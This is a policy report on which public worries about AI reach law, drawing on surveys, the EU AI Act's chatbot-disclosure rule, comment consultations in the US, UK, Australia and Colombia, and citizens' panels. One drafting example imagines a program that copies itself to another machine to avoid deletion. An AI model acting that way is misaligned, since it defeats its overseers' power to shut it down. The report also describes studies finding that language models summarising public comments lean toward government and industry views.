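# Which public concerns about AI become law, and what is lost on the way

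## What do people fear from AI, and what makes a fear usable in law?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do work people associate with human thought, such as writing, recognising a face, scoring a loan application or holding a conversation. Companies and public bodies have taken up these systems quickly, and governments have started to write laws about them. The European Union adopted the broadest of these, the AI Act, in 2024. The United States has no general federal law on AI, and most of its rules come from the states.

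People describe their worries about AI in much wider terms than any statute uses. They fear that machines will slip out of human control, that their work will disappear, or that a computer will judge them without a person ever looking at their case. Some fear that AI will kill everyone. A worry that nobody has yet turned into a proposal is a *concern*. A *legislative ask* is a specific demand on lawmakers that settles who must do what, when, and who enforces it. A legislature can vote on an ask, but someone must first turn the concern into one, and parts of the concern are usually lost in the process.

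### What people tell pollsters

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent US surveys, and in all five more people viewed AI negatively than positively. Roser included only surveys with random samples, because panels that anyone can join produce strange results. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% in a random sample.

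Two polls found more people worried about AI than positive about it, though the wording of the question changed the size of the gap. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life leaves people more excited, more concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. Quinnipiac University asks whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. Its March results, which have no middle group, were 55% for harm and 34% for good. Pew's ratio of concerned to excited people has risen from about two to one in 2021, when the wording was slightly different, to more than five to one.

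These figures measure how people feel about AI in general. The most useful recent source on what they want done about it is a poll of 2,140 adults run in late September 2026 by the AP-NORC Center, a joint venture of the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought development was too slow. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many felt that way about protecting American workers. Only about half gave the same weight to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Respondents did not have to say what human control would consist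 of.

The extreme end of the range has its own number. In September 2026 Quinnipiac's interviewers asked: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" As Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser takes the combined 73% to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists, which is fair enough, though a person can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely. A differently built question gives a much lower figure. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues. So the share of Americans who fear extinction from AI is 73%, or 27%, and the share for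 whom AI as a whole is a leading political issue is 6%. A politician deciding how to spend the week may well care most about the 6%. (Theories of agenda-setting, the process by which lawmakers come to treat some problems as needing action and others not, deal with exactly this.)

Asked which concerned them more, 52% of the same Quinnipiac respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, meaning systems that act on their own. They agreed more on remedies. 91% thought it important for the country to set up guardrails, and 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slows development.

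*How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents about eight specific uses of AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, ran it in late 2024 with the Alan Turing Institute, the national AI research centre. Three-quarters of respondents were concerned about driverless cars, 63% about mental health chatbots, 59% about software that assesses welfare claims and 39% about facial recognition by the police. Concern about police facial recognition was higher among Black (57%) and Asian (52%) respondents. Large majorities also saw benefits in some of these uses, and 91% thought police facial recognition beneficial. Laws and regulations would make 72% more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier.

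None of this generalises worldwide. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries it polled (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

### How the question changes the ranking

Polls differ on which fear of AI ranks first, and much of the difference comes from whether pollsters give people a list to choose from or let them answer in their own words.

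Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, in which 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. Pew asked this group to give the main reason in their own words, then sorted the answers into themes. The most common theme, raised by 27% of them, was the erosion of human abilities and connections, such as people getting lazy or losing the ability to think for themselves. Other themes were the accuracy of information (18%), people's ability to control AI (17%), and crime and other malicious uses (11%).

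In the Pew survey, 17% of 57%, or about one adult in ten, brought up control unprompted, while eight in ten in the AP-NORC poll called it a high priority when a pollster read it out. Part of this gap comes from how the questions were asked. Pew did not put the risk question to people who rated the risks as medium, and naming your main reason is a stiffer test than approving an item. The polls were also separated by fifteen months of alarming news about AI agents. These differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. Most people seem to be concerned about control even though it isn't the first risk that comes to mind.

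Concern about jobs varies even more with how the question is asked. Job loss is not among the four themes that Pew's write-up singles out from the open answers. But when Pew asked about jobs directly in its June 2026 survey, 71% expected AI to mean fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Job loss was also the top fear, at 64%, in an American survey by Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, as The Decoder reports. The share was lower in open interviews. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries and adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. According to SmarterX's summary, the leading worry was unreliable output at 26.7%, followed by jobs and the economy at 22.3% and loss of human autonomy at 21.9%. All of the interviewees were Claude users, so they don't represent the public well,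 and it is not surprising that people who rely on a tool every day complain first about its mistakes.

One reason for the difference may be that people expect job losses to fall on others. A British study by King's College London found that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects and six in ten expected it to destroy more jobs than it creates, but people were somewhat less worried about their own jobs.

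The fear of losing skills is steadier. It was the top concern in Pew's open answers and on the British list for general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, where 66% ticked the worry that people will get worse at solving problems and thinking critically. The British percentages also need care, because respondents could tick as many items as they liked, and the researchers wrote a separate list for each technology around themes such as accuracy, bias and accountability. For welfare software, 60% ticked overreliance on technology and 54% ticked a lack of transparency in decisions, although only 18% had ever heard of the use. These answers are considered reactions to a description, expressed in terms that policy researchers chose.

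Pew deliberately avoids technical terms in its polls. Eileen Yam, who directs its research on science and society, told 80,000 Hours that a term such as "algorithmic bias" would never appear in a question for the general public. Plain wording helps keep a poll accurate, but it is far from the language a lawyer could use to draft a law. People can also interpret a plainly worded question differently. In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, secondraven describes asking 500 American adults a standard question about AI's benefits and drawbacks, then interviewing them about their answers. People who had been thinking of their own daily use answered almost the opposite way from people who had been thinking of society.

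A lawmaker can reasonably take a high score on a list as proof that a measure would meet little resistance, but it is weaker evidence that voters will notice if the measure is never passed.

### What a legislative ask has to contain

Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the AP-NORC story, named job losses as his main worry, pictured driverless trucks on the interstate day and night, and then mentioned the film *Terminator*. His fears are easy to understand, but none of them could go into a bill as he described them. A drafter would have to supply five things.

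The drafter needs *a defined harm*, an event or condition that a court or inspector could recognise. "Losing control of AI" might mean a car that ignores its driver, a caseworker who approves whatever the computer suggests, or a program that copies itself to another machine to avoid deletion, and these call for different rules. The drafter must also name *a responsible party*, because a regulator cannot fine "AI" itself. The AI Act mostly distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use it in their work. The law needs *a trigger or threshold* for when the duty begins, such as a type of use, a size of company, an amount of computing power, or an accident. It also needs *a required act* that the responsible party can do and an outsider can check, and "behave responsibly" is too vague for either. Finally, the law needs *an enforcer* with the power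 to investigate and to impose some consequence.

Most public concerns about AI lack much of the detail a law needs, but poll questions sometimes come close to supplying it. The proposal that 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported has a responsible party (companies developing AI) and a required act (meeting independent safety standards). It leaves out who writes the standards, whether a three-person start-up must meet them, and what happens to a company that does not. In the British survey, 88% thought it important that the government or a regulator be able to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. That power has an enforcer, an act and a trigger, but "serious" is hard to define.

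The missing pieces tend to come from people who draft for a living, such as officials, lawyers, trade associations and campaign groups. One place they offer them is a *public consultation*, in which a government invites anyone to comment in writing on a plan or draft. Institutional filtering is the hypothesis that demands already phrased as enforceable procedures pass into law more easily, whoever makes them. It can be tested against the record of submissions on the AI Act.

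Where a demand appears in a law matters as much as whether it appears. An *operative provision* is a part of a law that creates a duty, ban, right or penalty. EU laws open with numbered *recitals*, introductory paragraphs that explain the lawmakers' aims. The AI Act has 180 of them before its 113 articles. Judges consult recitals when an article is unclear, but a recital creates no duty by itself, so no company can be fined for ignoring one. Negotiators who cannot agree on an article can therefore settle for a recital, which gives each side part of what it wanted.

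### From "is this a person?" to Article 50

People dislike not knowing whether they are dealing with a machine. This concern makes a good test because it is simple and it became law. In the British survey, 63% ticked it as a worry about mental health chatbots, compared with 68% for the loss of human interaction and 62% for misleading advice. The survey came after the AI Act and cannot have influenced it, but the worry is much older.

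In April 2019, 52 experts appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, to advise it on AI published ethics guidelines. The guidelines included a right to know when one is interacting with an AI system and, where needed, the option to choose a human instead. They defined the harm more precisely, as a machine passing for a person. The option to choose a human would also let people act on what they were told, which disclosure alone would not. But the guidelines were not binding, and a company that ignored them risked at most some embarrassment.

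The Commission took up the idea in a policy paper of February 2020, on which it held a public consultation, and again in its draft law of April 2021. The draft required providers to design their systems so that people learn they are talking to AI, which gave the rule a responsible party and a required act. It no longer included the choice of a human, and it made an exception for cases where the circumstances made it obvious that people were dealing with a machine. Dropping the choice made the rule far cheaper to follow, because staffing a telephone line costs a company a great deal and printing "you are chatting with an AI" costs almost nothing.

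The European Parliament's version of June 2023 would have expanded the notice to include, where relevant, which functions used AI, whether a human was overseeing the system, who was responsible for its decisions and how to object. None of that got into the final article on chatbots. The negotiators did add a deadline, requiring that people be informed by the first interaction at the latest, and a standard for what counts as "obvious". The resulting duty is Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which the Act set to apply from 2 August 2026.

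| Element | What Article 50 and the rules around it supply |
|---|---|
| Defined harm | A person takes a machine for a human being |
| Responsible party | The provider of the system, wherever in the world it is based, if it sells into the EU |
| Trigger | The system is meant to interact directly with people, and its nature would not be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person |
| Required act | Design the system so that people learn, clearly and by the first interaction, that it is AI |
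| Enforcer | National authorities, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower) |

Someone who uses a mental health chatbot in Lisbon has gained quite a lot from this duty. It applies whether or not the Act classes the system as high-risk, nobody has to prove an injury, and an inspector can check compliance by opening the app.

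Some of the public concern is lost in the article. The test of obviousness assumes an observant, well-informed person, and someone looking for mental health support at three in the morning may be neither. Recital 132 asks providers to take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, but recitals are not binding. The article also exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crimes, unless members of the public use them to report a crime. It does not cover a person who has a chatbot write their messages and sends them under their own name, because the AI never interacts directly with the recipient. Nor does it address the worries on either side of this one in the British survey, since a lonely person who knows the voice is a machine is still talking to a machine, and a clearly labelled chatbot can still give terrible advice.

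### Grading what survives

We can compare outcomes like this one across many concerns by asking separately how strong the resulting rule is and how much of the original worry it covers. We call the rule's strength its *strength of survival* and grade it on five levels.

1. Absent. No part of the law or of any official strategy takes up the concern.
2. Named only in a recital or strategy. Lawmakers or officials acknowledge the concern, and nobody has to do anything.
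3. Study or reporting duty. Somebody must investigate or report. The AI Act, for example, obliges the Commission to report by August 2028 on whether the list of systems in Article 50 needs changing.
4. Procedural duty. Somebody must take certain steps, such as testing, documenting or informing, and may then go ahead. Article 50(1) belongs here.
5. Ban or hard limit. The law forbids the activity, or forbids it beyond some fixed point.

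*Coverage* is a separate measure of how many of the people, situations and harms in the original concern the rule reaches. It is a reasoned judgment of the kind the Lisbon example calls for, with no numerical scale. Article 50(1) covers most of the narrow worry about mistaking a machine for a person but very little of the wider worry that chatbots will replace human company, yet its strength grade is the same in both cases.

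Both measures are this report's own, and a legal scholar might well draw the lines elsewhere. The grades rank kinds of provision, not their effects, so a procedural duty backed by large fines can change more behaviour than a higher-graded ban that no authority enforces. A provision can also score high on one measure and low on the other. The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work and in schools, except for medical and safety uses. That ban gets the top grade for strength, but it doesn't help someone in a shop or at a football ground who simply does not want a computer reading their face.

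## Who answers when governments ask for comments on AI?

In principle, a public consultation is the easiest way to turn a concern into law, because anyone can respond. The best documented recent case in AI policy is from the United States. On 23 January 2025, President Trump ordered officials to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days, and two weeks later the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments on what it should contain. The call closed on 15 March, and in late April the government published 10,068 responses. The EU's 2020 consultation had preceded a draft law, but the Action Plan would be advisory, so comments could directly influence only the president's strategy.

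The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, used AI software to go through the responses. According to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), 9,313 of them, about 93%, came from individuals. Around 40% of these people gave no name or an obvious pseudonym. About 95% of the individual submissions dealt with AI and copyright, and many of those discussed the effects on artists.

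The copyright figure is a good reason not to read the responses as an opinion poll. Copyright was not among the leading themes in Pew's open answers, which came from a random sample. The people who wrote to the White House were self-selected, and evidently many were artists or cared about artists. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) calls the responses a "representative snapshot" of American opinion, but they are not statistically representative.

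### How the sorting works

NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, removed "any duplicative or non-responsive submissions" before publishing the responses, according to its *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*. It gives no count of the removed submissions, so an outsider cannot tell whether the duplicates were accidental repeats or form letters from a campaign.

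IFP judged over 90% of the 9,313 individual submissions to be extremely short, negative in tone and without substance. It then picked out the 721 submissions sent by organisations as the most likely to contain substantive policy ideas. This left out every individual submission, but if a little over 90% of them were empty, several hundred were not, possibly more than all the organisations sent in. Selecting comments by sender may be good enough for helping policymakers find usable ideas quickly, which was IFP's aim, but it ignores what the comments contain.

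IFP also extracted 4,784 recommendations, tagged them by topic and, where it could, noted which government office would have to act. A recommendation with those fields filled in is close to being a request to legislators. When someone wrote only that AI is theft, the software had very little to enter in them.

Carvão and colleagues, who worked at Harvard, used a much looser test on the same responses. They had a Google language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, label each comment with up to two of six "worldviews", keep any comment with a substantive opinion on AI policy, and discard any that was "unserious, off-topic, or too vague". It discarded 485 comments, just under 5%, whereas IFP found that most of the public had sent in nothing of substance. The results differ mostly because IFP was looking for policy ideas and the Harvard team for opinions.

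The Harvard paper quotes two of the discarded comments. One reads "Please bring some data centers to Utah!" In the other, the writer says that AI "has no place in the future of America" and calls it a "huckster scam". Carvão and colleagues stress that they are not judging these views and removed the comments only because they contained no "constructive or actionable input".

The "actionable" test is neutral to the extent that it removed both a supporter and an opponent of AI. There is also a practical case for it, because an official writing a plan cannot do much with the word "scam". *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

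But "too vague" doesn't describe either comment well. The one about Utah names an act and a place, and the White House did eventually promise faster permits for data centres. The writer of the other takes a clear position on whether America should push ahead with AI, but the president's order had already settled that question. The writer doesn't propose anything that someone already committed to AI could carry out.

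The model could assign a commenter one of six worldviews: accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, supporter of public interest AI or national security hawk. All six are views about how to develop AI, and none fits someone who is simply against it. The model gave no valid second label to 463 responses, which Carvão and colleagues describe as strongly opposed to the current direction of AI but without detailed recommendations. These commenters complained of stolen creative work, lost jobs and environmental damage, and some wanted a halt to further development. A halt would be a ban, the top grade for strength of survival. It is a very definite demand, though a drafter would still have to work out who enforces it and against whom.

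The Harvard category of "civil society" contains 9,318 comments, from the individuals but also from every trade association and from big companies outside the technology sector, such as JPMorgan. The researchers chose 45 responses for close reading, all from organisations. The quotations therefore come from organisations, even though individuals wrote most of the civil society comments.

Tran and colleagues used the crudest filter, length, on 13,698 comments they had gathered on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The team downloaded comments in bulk from NITRD, so the Action Plan comments are probably among them, and the study is not independent evidence about a different public. The team removed attachments shorter than two pages because earlier research had found such comments unlikely to contain much. That took out 10,452 comments, about 80% of them from individuals.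 After dropping mass campaigns and some other material, the team had 2,664 left.

They then counted the sources each commenter cited. For comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. This counts against the common suspicion that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material, though companies have other channels, including lobbying and testimony to Congress. Individuals cited the fewest sources, 38% fewer than businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at about three times the rate of individual firms, which Tran and colleagues read as a division of labour within industry.

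Citations are only one kind of evidence, as Tran and colleagues acknowledge when they mention personal stories and moral arguments. An illustrator who has lost commissions to an image generator can describe the harm firsthand, even though she may well have nothing to cite.

Whether officials should filter out short comments depends on what the consultation is for. In BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who works on AI risk, said this kind of exercise is meant to gauge public opinion. If so, a thousand one-line complaints are useful data, and a length rule discards them. A filter makes more sense if officials are collecting proposals. The White House's call for comments on the Action Plan asked for "priority actions", so it was collecting proposals, but most people who answered seem to have thought it was gauging public opinion.

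### What reached the plan

The White House published the 28-page plan on 23 July 2025. Two groups have compared it with the comments, using quite different methods.

Stephanie Forbes and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan made the first comparison for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They identified the main trends in the 755 comments from organisations and looked for each one in the plan. The plan included education and training in AI (including retraining for workers), data centres with the energy to run them, and partnerships between government and industry. It left out guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and guardrails on high-risk uses of AI, which were three of the organisations' most common priorities. The White House also added ideas of its own, such as making "woke AI" a top priority, though only a few organisations had cared about it.

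The concerns that made it into the plan rank only as named in a strategy on the strength scale, because the plan has no legal force. The plan leaves out copyright, though President Trump argued in the speech launching it that copyright enforcement should not go so far as to hold back innovation. He also signed three executive orders that do bind federal agencies, on "woke AI", permits for data centres and exports of American AI.

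This kind of matching has limits. Forbes and Zweifel-Keegan report no counts for their trends, so it is hard to know how many commenters made a "common" request. They did not match the individuals' comments, although they note that nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals raised copyright. A match also doesn't show that the comments influenced the White House. The administration had just been promoting a $90 billion investment in data centres and energy in Pennsylvania, so it already supported both.

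Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, did include individuals. They compared the topics that individuals, academics and companies wrote about with those in the plan, using word counts and topic modelling, in which software finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same documents. The researchers interpret each group as a topic, and the software estimates how much of each document belongs to it. Individuals wrote mostly about AI's effects on people's lives, while the other groups wrote more about how to develop it. The plan was closest to the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development.

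A topic model can identify what a text is about, but usually not what its author wants. A company asking for a data centre and a neighbour fighting one would both score highly on data centres. The overlap with the private sector therefore doesn't prove that companies got what they asked for. The IAPP comparison helps because it matched requests rather than vocabulary, and it also found that the plan reflected much of what industry had asked for.

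Organisations with professional policy staff asked for a privacy law and for rules on high-risk uses, and many of them pointed to an existing federal framework for managing AI risk as a model. These requests were in usable form but failed too, while "woke AI" was included with very few requests behind it. This counts against the explanation that individuals lost out because they put their worries badly, which is roughly what the institutional filtering hypothesis, with its stress on enforceable wording, predicts.

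The purpose of the call explains more of the gap. The office asked for comments on a plan that would set out the actions needed to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and would protect companies from "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". Anyone asking for new requirements was asking the office to work against its instructions. Part of the gap may still come from people writing to the wrong place. A privacy law needs Congress, and according to the IAPP, the plan leaves out legislative priorities. But this can't explain the gap on guardrails, some of which a president could order for federal agencies without a new law.

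The comments may have had some use elsewhere. When the government later asked for ideas on its AI research strategy, NITRD said it would also consider the responses to the Action Plan call. The new call drew 333 responses.

### Australia, Colombia and an earlier American call

Even officials who were more willing to regulate AI have struggled with public comments. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three consultations from 2023 and 2024. Australia asked about responsible AI in general. The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Colombia's science ministry asked about a draft roadmap for the ethical use of AI.

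| | Australia | United States (NTIA) | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Submissions | 510, of which 447 are public | 326 | 73 |
| From individuals | 161 of the public ones (36%) | 241 (74%) | 1 (1.4%) |
| Largest other group | Firms, 106 | Firms, 30 | Academics, 42 |
| What the government did next | Published a response that linked concerns to measures, and set up a temporary expert group | Published a report without showing how the comments had shaped it | Published the final roadmap six days after the call closed, with the draft's structure and content intact |

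The Colombian categories are uncertain because the ministry's form asked about sector and expertise but did not reliably separate people writing for an employer from people writing for themselves. Still, few ordinary Colombians could have taken part. The ministry released the draft two days before the call opened but did not attach it to the announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find.

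The American call was open to all, but NTIA asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. People with a stake in open models dominated the responses. Australia made the most effort, holding a virtual town hall for 345 people and eleven smaller roundtables. Its call coincided with the official inquiry report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded welfare money back from recipients. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have encouraged Australians to respond.

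They conclude that none of the three governments was responsive. Their own evidence makes this seem a little harsh on Australia, which did respond, though with something far short of a law. Officials there answered specific submissions, including one from an anonymous individual, and set up the expert group on guardrails after commenters had asked for specialised oversight. The group worked until the end of September 2024.

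The verdict is easier to accept for Colombia. The ministry told Moreno by email that its staff had analysed the comments and included the relevant ones in the final text. A team can read 73 forms in six days, but the final roadmap does not identify any change that came from them.

All three governments could use or ignore the answers as they liked. But in formal rulemaking in the United States, where an agency turns a statute into a binding rule, the agency must consider the comments, and courts expect it to answer the significant ones. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) assembled 42.3 million comments on the work of 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, on all subjects, not only AI. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. Among comments that the researchers' software linked to a change in the rule, agencies adopted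 the commenter's wording for 26% of those linked to a new provision and 11% of those linked to a modified one.

These percentages cover only the comments that the researchers could link to an agency response, about 18% of the total. Language models did most of the labelling, and people who checked 70 cases of adopted wording confirmed 80% of them. A response also doesn't prove that a comment had influence. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies have reason to cite comments they reject, because doing so makes the rule easier to defend in court. Even so, comments seem to change binding rules fairly often when the law requires a response, and the White House had no such duty over the Action Plan.

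### The British consultation on copyright

The United Kingdom looks like an outlier. Its government consulted on copyright and AI from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, overlapping with the American call for comments, and heard much the same worry. But the design was very different, because the government set out four options and said it preferred a copyright exception that would let developers train AI on protected works unless the owner opted out.

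The government received 11,520 responses, 10,110 of them through its online form. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a progress statement from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives the preferences of those who used the form.

| Option | Support |
|---|---|
| Require a licence in all cases | 88% |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| Exception with an opt-out (the government's preference) | 3% |
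| Broad exception with no opt-out | 0.5% |

In March 2026 the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* announced that the government no longer preferred the opt-out, citing strong views from the consultation as one reason.

Individuals sent many of these responses, and over 3,000 of all responses were based on templates from interested organisations. American researchers would have excluded many of them. They counted in Britain, partly because the government had written the options that respondents chose from. An artist who complained to the White House that AI companies were stealing her work could have made the same complaint in Britain by choosing "require a licence in all cases", which also names an action and implies who must take it.

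It is less clear that the consultation itself changed the policy. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026), a note by a London law firm, describes a backlash from the creative industries that led the two Houses of Parliament to send a data bill back and forth. In the compromise, the government agreed to publish a report and an economic assessment by 18 March 2026. Parliament had settled this before the government released the 88% figure, so that figure cannot have caused the standoff. The National Law Review attributes the responses to a "well-coordinated campaign" by high-profile rights holders. The same organised interests probably produced both the votes in Parliament and the lopsided count, and the consultation gave them a figure to cite.

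Creators also gained less than the headline suggests. The government says that it will not reform copyright until it is confident of meeting its objectives, and that it sees no consensus on how to do so. For now, the law stays as it is, the option 7% chose. Creators did get a statutory requirement for the government to publish the report and the assessment. This counts as a reporting duty on the strength scale, and the government has met it.

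Progress on related concerns has been slow. Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, with more than 10,000 signatures, called for a legal duty on developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. The government replied in August 2026 that it had committed to looking at best practice. It had also planned a consultation for summer 2026 on digital replicas (AI copies of a person's voice or face). In the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (2026), dated 13 October, committee chair Caroline Dinenage was still asking when the consultation would begin and which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright.

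The British comments helped to stop a change that creators feared, but so far they have not produced the rule that creators wanted. In any country, a consultation can probably stop a proposal more easily than it can produce a new rule, because a government can drop a proposal without agreeing on a replacement.

### What machines miss when they read the comments

After the British consultation closed, the government promised that a person would read every response without the help of AI. About eighty officials did the work, reading roughly 144 responses each. They also simplified the answers by sorting them by theme and by positive or negative sentiment, but they recorded more complex ideas that did not fit a heading.

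Eighty people could not do the same for 700,000 comments, the number the EPA once received on an air quality standard. *DOCKET* reports that at least seven US federal agencies already use AI tools to help analyse comments. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that they should do so openly. Software would group comments by the issues they raise, and agencies would disclose how much weight they gave to each kind. Form letters would count as a sign of how much the public cares, but not as independent technical evidence. This would keep information that NITRD and Tran and colleagues deleted.

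The results then depend heavily on the instructions given to the model. In the Harvard study, one line of the instructions determined whether a comment was kept or discarded. Carvão and colleagues checked Gemini's labels against a second model's, and the two agreed on about 99% of the labels for type of institution and about 85% of those for worldview. But two models can agree and both be wrong, especially if they follow the same instructions.

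*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) includes instructions for scoring texts about the EU's AI Act by how concerned the writer is about safety. A brief remark such as "we need safe AI" earns one or two points. A strong demand, such as one for "mandatory safety testing", earns four. A model could apply this scale with perfect consistency and still mostly measure how well people write policy demands. Someone terrified of AI who wrote only a brief remark would be scored as mildly concerned, while a lobbyist with no strong feelings could score a four.

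Models may have leanings as well. Spangher and colleagues had language models suggest changes to proposed rules, and found that only 18% to 30% of the models' points matched real comments. Most of the models aligned most closely with government and industry commenters, and least with labour unions. Overlap with the claims of government commenters reached 68%, while overlap with the unions' claims fell as low as 26%. Instructing a model to answer as a particular kind of person did not remove the skew. Writing comments is a different task from summarising them, so this doesn't prove that an agency's software would play down what unions say, but an agency ought to check before relying on it.

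A more ambitious idea is to let AI speak for people directly. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), an AI agent represents one person in a policy discussion. Its instructions forbid it to attribute views to that person that they did not express, or to accept a proposal on their behalf. But the agent may change the position it argues for, for instance when another participant disproves the reason the person gave. Some people would change their minds at that point, but others would keep their conclusion and look for a better reason. An agent that had changed its position would then be arguing against those people in their own name.

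## Do citizens' panels and workshops produce demands that lawmakers use?

Anyone can answer a written consultation, but most people who do already care about the issue. In a *citizens' panel*, the organisers choose the participants, usually by lot, and pay them to hear evidence and debate it before making recommendations. With a few days and a good facilitator, such a group should be able to work out who should do what about a concern, which is most of what a demand for legislation needs. Several such groups have discussed AI and published recommendations, but evidence that lawmakers used them is much harder to find.

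### Sixty Belgians and nine messages

The fullest account of the procedure is *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), a report from Belgium's presidency of the EU Council. Belgium convened a panel on AI while it chaired the EU's Council of national ministers in the first half of 2024. A contractor posted personal letters to 16,200 random addresses, sending half to people in less favourable circumstances because they volunteer less often. Of the 1,170 people who signed up, the organisers drew 60 by lot, balancing region, language, age, sex, origin and economic circumstances, and gave over a third of the places to people under 25. Even so, only 10 of the 60 members (about 17%) had left school at lower secondary level or before, against a target of 22%. Each member received €320 for three weekends.

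The first weekend opened with demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, and experts then answered questions about them. On the second weekend, small groups rotated through themes such as work, health and defence, and sorted possible effects into desirable and undesirable ones. On the third, more experts criticised the draft, the panel revised it, and everyone voted on each message. All nine messages passed almost unanimously, but the question was "Do you agree to put this message in the report", which a person could answer yes to without much liking the message.

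The organisers shaped the wording by suggesting that the citizens discuss how AI might develop "rather than give recommendations", for fear that technical advice would soon be out of date. They also kept explanations of how AI works out of the discussions, because they saw citizens' expertise as social and human. The result is a set of broad "key messages", with more concrete ideas further down as "avenues to explore". The message on work is that AI must help people without replacing them, which no inspector could enforce. The avenues would be more useful to someone drafting a bill. They include a minimum age for some AI applications, a power for the EU to force companies to withdraw systems that break its rules, and a document in which the maker of a deepfake asks the person shown for permission.

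When the subject called for it, panel members could spot problems that legal drafters face, such as naming a responsible party. Without a lawyer's help, one member objected to making polluters pay for AI's energy use because it was hard to say whether the polluter was the user or the developer.

The panel did make a precise demand on deepfakes. Its members were surprised to learn that the AI Act treated deepfakes as low risk, and they asked for the high-risk category instead. High-risk systems need testing, documentation and human oversight, whereas the Act mainly requires deepfakes to be disclosed. The demand named the law and the part to change, much like an amendment, but it came too late. The European Parliament had adopted the Act on 13 March 2024, ten days before the panel's second weekend, and the panel presented its report on 25 May, four days after ministers gave the Act their final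 approval. In its press release, Press Club's *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, the presidency acknowledged that some distance remained between the citizens' concerns and the Act.

The panel also changed its members' minds. On a five-point scale, average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether members were reassured by what they learned, such as the estimate in their own report that 7% of jobs will disappear, or by spending three weekends with demonstrations and guest speakers. In either case, the report gives ministers the views of sixty people who no longer think quite as the wider public does. Supporters of deliberation see this change as its purpose, but it makes a panel a poor measure of what the public fears.

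### Where the job worry went in Liverpool

Two workshops that ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, commissioned in September 2024 show the effect of the organisers' choices most clearly. *AI and the Missions for Government* (Harris, Kinsella and Mendez-Sayer, 2024) reports that 40 people took part for a day each, 21 in Liverpool and 19 in Cambridge. A recruitment firm chose them to broadly reflect the UK population and to have varying knowledge of AI, and each received £180. They sat in groups of seven or eight, with at least one AI specialist at each table.

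Participants discussed AI in health, policing, education and energy, four areas in which the new Labour government had set itself "missions". Each group began with a prepared list of problems drawn from Labour's manifesto and think-tank papers. Participants could add to the list, and each then chose one or two problems to discuss.

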